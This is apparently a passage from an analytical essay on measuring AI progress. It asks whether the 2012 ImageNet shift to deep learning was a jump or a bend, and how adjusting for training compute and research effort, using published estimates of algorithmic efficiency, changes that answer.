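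In a January note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), one of METR's main authors thinks there is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but finds little data on how. In one forecasting model, changing the assumption about that acceleration can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

### Why the 2012 record can't support the same comparison

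Epoch AI's method needs more results than ImageNet's five winners. Its first fit uses at least four or five results, which leaves one winner to predict or none. No winner appeared within six months of the one before, so the main error measure would have nothing to average. The stability check also fails. If we drop one of the last three winners, two lines pass exactly through the remaining four, so RSS is zero and BIC, where lower is better, goes to minus infinity. If we drop one of the first two, we can't estimate the old rate from the one that is left.

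The study could also separate the type of system from the date, because developers kept releasing non-reasoning models after the first reasoning models came out. ImageNet's winners changed type all at once, so fitting a separate line to each type is the same as fitting two lines with a break in 2012.

We can partly avoid this problem by including conventional entries that lost, which adds the 2012 runner-up as a third conventional result. The best conventional log error then fell by only 0.04 a year, about a twelfth of the deep winners' rate. But the runner-up, the University of Tokyo, cut its log error by 0.27 a year over the same three contests, more than half the deep winners' rate. Tokyo's rate probably includes some catching up with better rivals, and the best-entry rate depends on who entered, so neither is a reliable slope for conventional methods.

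## Adjusting for computing power and research effort

All the models compared so far describe progress as a function of the date. But error rates fall because people put computing power and work into lowering them, and both inputs grew quickly in the 2010s. A bend in the ImageNet record could therefore mean that deep learning increased the progress made per unit of input, or that the inputs grew faster while each unit produced about as much progress as before.

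### Two ways to adjust

The simpler method replaces the date on the horizontal axis with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose each doubling of compute lowers log error on some benchmark by 0.1. Compute doubles 0.6 times a year at first and 2.1 times a year later, roughly the rates Sevilla and colleagues found before and after the compute trend bent.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
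|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of compute so far | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Error | 30% | 28.3% | 26.6% | 21.6% | 17.5% |
| Fall in log error that year | | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Fall in log error per doubling | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Log error bends sharply at year 2 when plotted against the date but follows a straight line when plotted against log compute. The coefficients L and S also change meaning on the compute axis, where a jump means a new method reaches a lower error with the same compute, and a bend means each doubling of compute brings a larger improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar change of axis when they plotted TasteVal results against the Epoch Capabilities Index.

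The other method keeps the date and adds the inputs to the segmented-regression equation:

y = a + b·t + c·ln(compute) + d·ln(effort) + L·D + S·(t − T)·D + noise

We fit this model with and without the L and S terms and use an F test to see whether those terms still improve the fit. If they don't, the inputs can account for the break.

This test estimates six coefficients, so we can't run it on ImageNet's five winners. We also lack comparable compute figures for the 2010 and 2011 winners, because they weren't neural networks and the usual formula applies only to those. The formula multiplies the operations needed to process one photograph by three (to include the learning step), by the number of photographs and by the number of passes through them.

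### The compute needed to match AlexNet

We can also measure how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet. They trained public re-creations of later networks on ImageNet and measured the compute each needed to match their own AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training run about 11 times cheaper over that period.

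GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. Each pass through the photographs took 2.6 times as much computing, but GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes. The compute required therefore halved about every 11 months until 2014 and about every year and a half afterwards. The size of this apparent slowdown depends on how long AlexNet trained. Hernandez and Brown found that it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If the original run had stopped there, the total gain would be 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the early halving time would be about 15 months.

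This measure can't show whether there was a break in 2012, because it starts with AlexNet. To test for one, we would need to know how much compute the conventional methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown believe AlexNet was a large advance by that standard but don't try to quantify it. They argue that the first system to achieve something new often saves far more compute than later refinements do, perhaps 100 times or more. Their example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Simply scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

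If they are right, an efficiency series that begins in 2012 leaves out the largest step. But their argument is about new capabilities in general, and nobody can measure AlexNet's share of that step without running the older methods at scale.

### Splitting the gains between compute and algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, came closer to the regression method. They collected more than a hundred ImageNet models and fitted accuracy to three inputs, namely training compute, the number of training photographs and the year. The year stands for algorithms, because anything that raised accuracy over time at fixed compute and data counts as a better algorithm. Their model is

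accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159·(year − 2012) + 0.154·ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019·(year − 2012) + 0.063·ln(data)

Here σ is the logistic function, D is the effective amount of data, and compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. Accuracy is top-1, the share of photographs for which the system's single best guess is right. We can use the fitted numbers to estimate how more compute and later methods would each have changed AlexNet's accuracy, with the same photographs.

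| | AlexNet's compute | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| Methods of 2015 | 68.8% | 73.2% |

Ten times the compute adds about 6 points to the 2012 methods but only 4 to the 2015 ones, so compute's share of the gain depends on whether we change compute or algorithms first. Erdil and Besiroglu average over every possible order, which gives Shapley values. In this example, compute contributes an average of 5.1 points (41 percent of the gain) and algorithms 7.4 (59 percent).

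For real pairs of models, they attributed between 25 and 70 percent of the improvement to algorithms. The share was 65 percent from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and about 42 percent from AlexNet to the strongest model they examined. They attributed about 30 to 55 percent to compute. They concluded that the two were about equally important overall, and that algorithms mattered more in the early years.

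They also estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. That is faster than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, though the interval includes it. They attribute the difference partly to the choice of target accuracy. An easy target makes algorithms look less important, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy, 6.7 months for 80 percent and less than one month for 88 percent. Hernandez and Brown had the same concern, but they found similar halving times for AlexNet's accuracy (16 months) and ResNet-50's (17 months).

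None of this tests for a break, because the model assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate and measures time in years from 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred a separate estimate for each year but had too few early AI models. They warn against concluding that the pace was constant.

### Estimates from language models

Newer estimates come mostly from language models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* uses its capability scale for this, in three steps.

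1. Take families of models built with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, so that the algorithms are the same within each family. Three generations of Meta's Llama models have enough data. Fit capability to the logarithm of compute within each one. The average slope, k, is 0.168.
2. Use k to subtract the effect of compute from every model's capability. What remains, b, is the quality of its algorithms. Among models at the frontier, b rises by 0.297 a year.
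3. Convert that into compute. To get the same gain from compute alone, developers would need exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times as much each year.

The sixfold figure has a range of 1 to 50, mainly because the slope k is uncertain. Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 implies a 20-fold yearly gain, while Llama 2's slope of 0.20 implies a fourfold gain. A lower slope means that compute adds less capability, so algorithms have to account for more of the observed progress.

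We can check the central estimate against the compute trend. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and subtracting the algorithmic part leaves about 0.25 for compute. With k at 0.168, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to produce that rise, close to Sevilla and colleagues' figure of more than fourfold. Compute and algorithms then contribute nearly equal shares, as they did on ImageNet.

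Other recent estimates range from well below this one to ten times above it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found a halving time of 8.4 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of running models at a given benchmark score, which fell by 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. After restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports only a 1.6-fold yearly gain when the data and model size stay fixed. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how little compute later models need to reach a level that others have already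 reached.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training at fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute for a given ImageNet accuracy | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 10) |
| 231 language models | Compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
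| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models | About 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Compute for a given capability | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to catch up with a given level | About 60-fold |

These figures shouldn't all agree, because they measure different things. Running a model and training one have different costs, and matching an earlier result is easier than achieving it first. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that better data may account for most of the gain. Adjusting for compute requires one of these figures, or an equivalent for 2005–2014, and the uncertainty in that figure makes the size of the adjusted break uncertain too.

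A constant yearly rate may also be the wrong description. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much individual innovations contributed to language models and found that their contributions depend on scale. At about 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms might reduce the compute needed by only 20-fold. At 2023 compute levels, about a million times larger, the reduction is around 3,360-fold. The switch from recurrent networks to transformers accounts for 72 percent of that on a log scale. Averaging the gain over a decade makes progress look steady, although most of it came from this one step, whose benefit grew with compute.

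AlexNet may have been a step of the same kind. A method that is no better than its rivals at small scale but much better at large scale bends the trend when results are plotted against compute, because each doubling of compute improves results more than before. Against time, the same method can look like a jump if its first users also use far more compute than anyone before them.

### Measuring research effort

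Economists have worked on the other input, people's work, for longer. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as a ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of the output / effective number of researchers

Dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers gives the number of effective researchers. A laboratory that spends $12 million a year when a researcher costs $120,000 has 100 effective researchers. If its budget rises to $30 million and the wage to $150,000, it has 200. This measure gives less weight to less able researchers, provided wages reflect ability, and it includes spending on equipment as well as people.

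"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its best-known example. The density of computer chips grew at a steady 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold, so growth per effective researcher fell by a factor of 18. A bend in a benchmark record could similarly come from a rapid rise in research effort, with productivity unchanged.

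How large the decline is depends on whose spending counts. It is 8-fold with a narrow definition of semiconductor research, 26-fold with a broad one, and 347-fold with Intel's spending alone. For AI around 2012, we have only rough measures of research effort, such as the number of authors, papers or contest entrants. The table below applies the ratio to ImageNet, using the number of teams to measure effort.

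| Contest | Fall in log error | Teams | Fall per team | Fall per team, allowing for duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| 2012 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.076 | 0.118 |
| 2013 | 0.34 | 18 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| 2014 | 0.56 | About 20 | 0.028 | 0.059 |

The yearly gain per team more than triples in 2012 and then returns almost exactly to its old level. After this adjustment the record looks like a pure jump, whereas the unadjusted log errors looked more like a bend. The last column raises the number of teams to the power 3/4 to allow for teams duplicating each other's work, as Bloom and colleagues do in a robustness check. Productivity in 2013 and 2014 is then about 1.6 times the 2011 level, so part of the bend reappears.

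If we put the same team counts into a regression, we get the opposite answer. Adding the log of the number of teams to the joined-line model, with the kink at the 2011 contest, doubles the estimated bend from −0.36 to −0.71 a year. This happens because the fitted coefficient has the wrong sign, implying that doubling the number of teams raises the winning error by 16 percent. The sign is wrong because the 2013 contest drew three times as many teams as 2012 but brought a smaller improvement. With one residual degree of freedom, the team-count term can fit noise.

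The two methods also make different assumptions about how research effort affects progress. In Bloom and colleagues' ratio, the number of researchers determines how fast output grows, so a one-time doubling of researchers permanently bends the record. In the regression, log effort shifts the level of the record, so a one-time doubling produces a jump. An analyst who thinks effort determines the growth rate should use cumulative effort in the regression instead of current effort.

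Team counts are a crude measure of research effort. They ignore how many people were on each team, how long they worked, and everyone who improved neural networks without entering the contest. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses a neural network trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers to summarise a team's track record in one number, as a measure of its skill. This number predicted a paper's citations and the quality of the journal that published it four to five times as well as common measures such as the authors' earlier citations.

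They then estimated how the improvement of each of 96 ImageNet models over its rivals varied with compute and this skill measure. A 1 percent increase in compute went with a 0.11 to 0.14 percent faster rate of progress, and a 1 percent increase in the skill measure with a 0.25 to 0.35 percent faster rate. The models are all deep networks published between 2012 and 2021, so the results don't show how effort affected progress before AlexNet. Because the skill measure was trained on citations, it may also give researchers higher scores for working on a fashionable topic, as deep learning soon became.

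### Why controlling for compute may remove the effect

The most serious objection to adjusting for compute is that compute rose partly because of deep learning. Systems built on hand-designed features could make only limited use of more computing, but a neural network can use it by growing larger. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research generally. They see the rapid growth of compute after deep learning as the investment response that economic theory predicts. If so, a regression that holds compute fixed removes much of the effect it is supposed to measure.

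Suppose a doubling of compute lowers log error by 0.05 before a new method arrives and by 0.10 afterwards. Compute grows by 0.6 doublings a year at first, and teams respond to the better returns by raising the rate to 2.1.

- The old rate of progress is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03 a year.
- With the new method and the old growth in compute, it would be 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06.
- With the new method and the faster growth, it is 2.1 × 0.10, or 0.21.

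The record bends by 0.18 a year, but we can attribute only 0.03 of that to the method if we hold the growth of compute fixed. Both numbers are correct. The smaller one measures the change in progress per unit of compute, and the larger one measures the total change that the method set off, including any effect through the growth of compute.

Growth in compute was also partly a cause of deep learning's success. Graphics processors were already fast and cheap by 2010, when the IDSIA group used them for its MNIST record, so we should control for that part of the growth. A possible compromise is to adjust only for better hardware and count the decision to buy more of it as part of the estimated effect. Hernandez and Brown put the growth of the largest AI training runs at 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, whereas Moore's law would have given about eightfold. If hardware improved at a steady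 rate throughout, subtracting its contribution lowers the rates of progress before and after 2012 equally and leaves the bend unchanged. The adjustment would shrink the bend only if researchers' switch to graphics processors counts as faster hardware.

A second difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved together. If log compute follows two straight lines that meet at the suspected break date, it is an exact combination of the terms already in the joined-line model. The regression then cannot separate the effect of compute from the bend, however many results it includes. Separating them requires results from times when compute departed from its own trend. A correlation of 0.9 between compute and the break term, after allowing for the other terms, makes the standard error of the bend 2.3 times as large, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 7 times as large. Epoch AI used families of models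 with the same recipe to get around this problem. Erdil and Besiroglu had to build prior assumptions into their fit, because without them about 5 percent of their resampled datasets gave unrealistic estimates of what data contributes.

Claims about how much compute explains need care because later models had both more compute and better algorithms. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that compute accounts for 71 percent of the variation in ImageNet performance, but some of that share is probably due to better algorithms.

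Compute estimates for the years before 2012 are also few and rough. Even for AlexNet, Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, while Hernandez and Brown's count of operations per photograph implies about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ for their re-creation. Random errors in these estimates shrink the estimated effect of compute towards zero. If the errors are as large as the true departures from the compute trend, the estimate is only half the real effect, and part of the effect of compute appears as a break.

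### What the adjustment does to a jump, a bend and a smooth curve

By a rough estimate, faster growth in compute accounts for a little over half of the ImageNet bend. Log error fell by 0.08 a year before the 2011 kink and 0.44 a year after it. If each doubling of compute produced the same improvement throughout, the faster growth would have raised the yearly fall from 0.08 to about 0.28 or 0.30, depending on whether the compute trend bent in 2012 or 2010. The remaining 0.15 or so is only about one and a half times the standard error of the original estimate of the bend, which is far from significant with five results.

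But the calculation assumes that the early winners came from the period of slow compute growth. If growth sped up in 2010, the date Sevilla and colleagues prefer, the 2011 winner already belonged to the faster period. The change would then have come too early to explain a bend in the benchmark record after the 2011 contest, and adjusting for compute would remove none of that bend.

The jump is the gap between AlexNet and the 2012 runner-up, whose errors differ by 0.47 on the log scale. The slow rate of 0.08 a year, at 0.6 compute doublings a year, is about 0.13 per doubling. At that rate, the runner-up would have needed roughly 12 times as much compute to match AlexNet. If AlexNet's training used 12 times as much compute as the runner-up's, which is plausible given a week of training on two graphics processors, the adjustment removes the whole jump.

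The estimate depends on whether Fisher vectors could have kept turning extra compute into accuracy at the old rate. If they had reached their limit, as the similar scores of the 2012 runners-up suggest, then 12 times the compute would have improved them little and the jump would remain. Running the Tokyo system with AlexNet's compute, or training a network like AlexNet with the Tokyo system's compute, could settle this. Hernandez and Brown found that AlexNet lost almost no accuracy when training stopped a third early, which weakly suggests that its lead didn't depend on using all of its compute.

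The adjustment helps the continuous reading most, but it also changes what that reading means. If the return on compute were constant, progress would be smooth when plotted against compute, and would bend when plotted against time only because compute grew faster. The cause of the bend matters for forecasts. If faster-growing inputs caused it, progress should fall back towards the old rate once spending on compute stops growing so quickly. If deep learning increased the progress from each doubling of compute, progress would still slow down in that case, but it would stay above the old rate.
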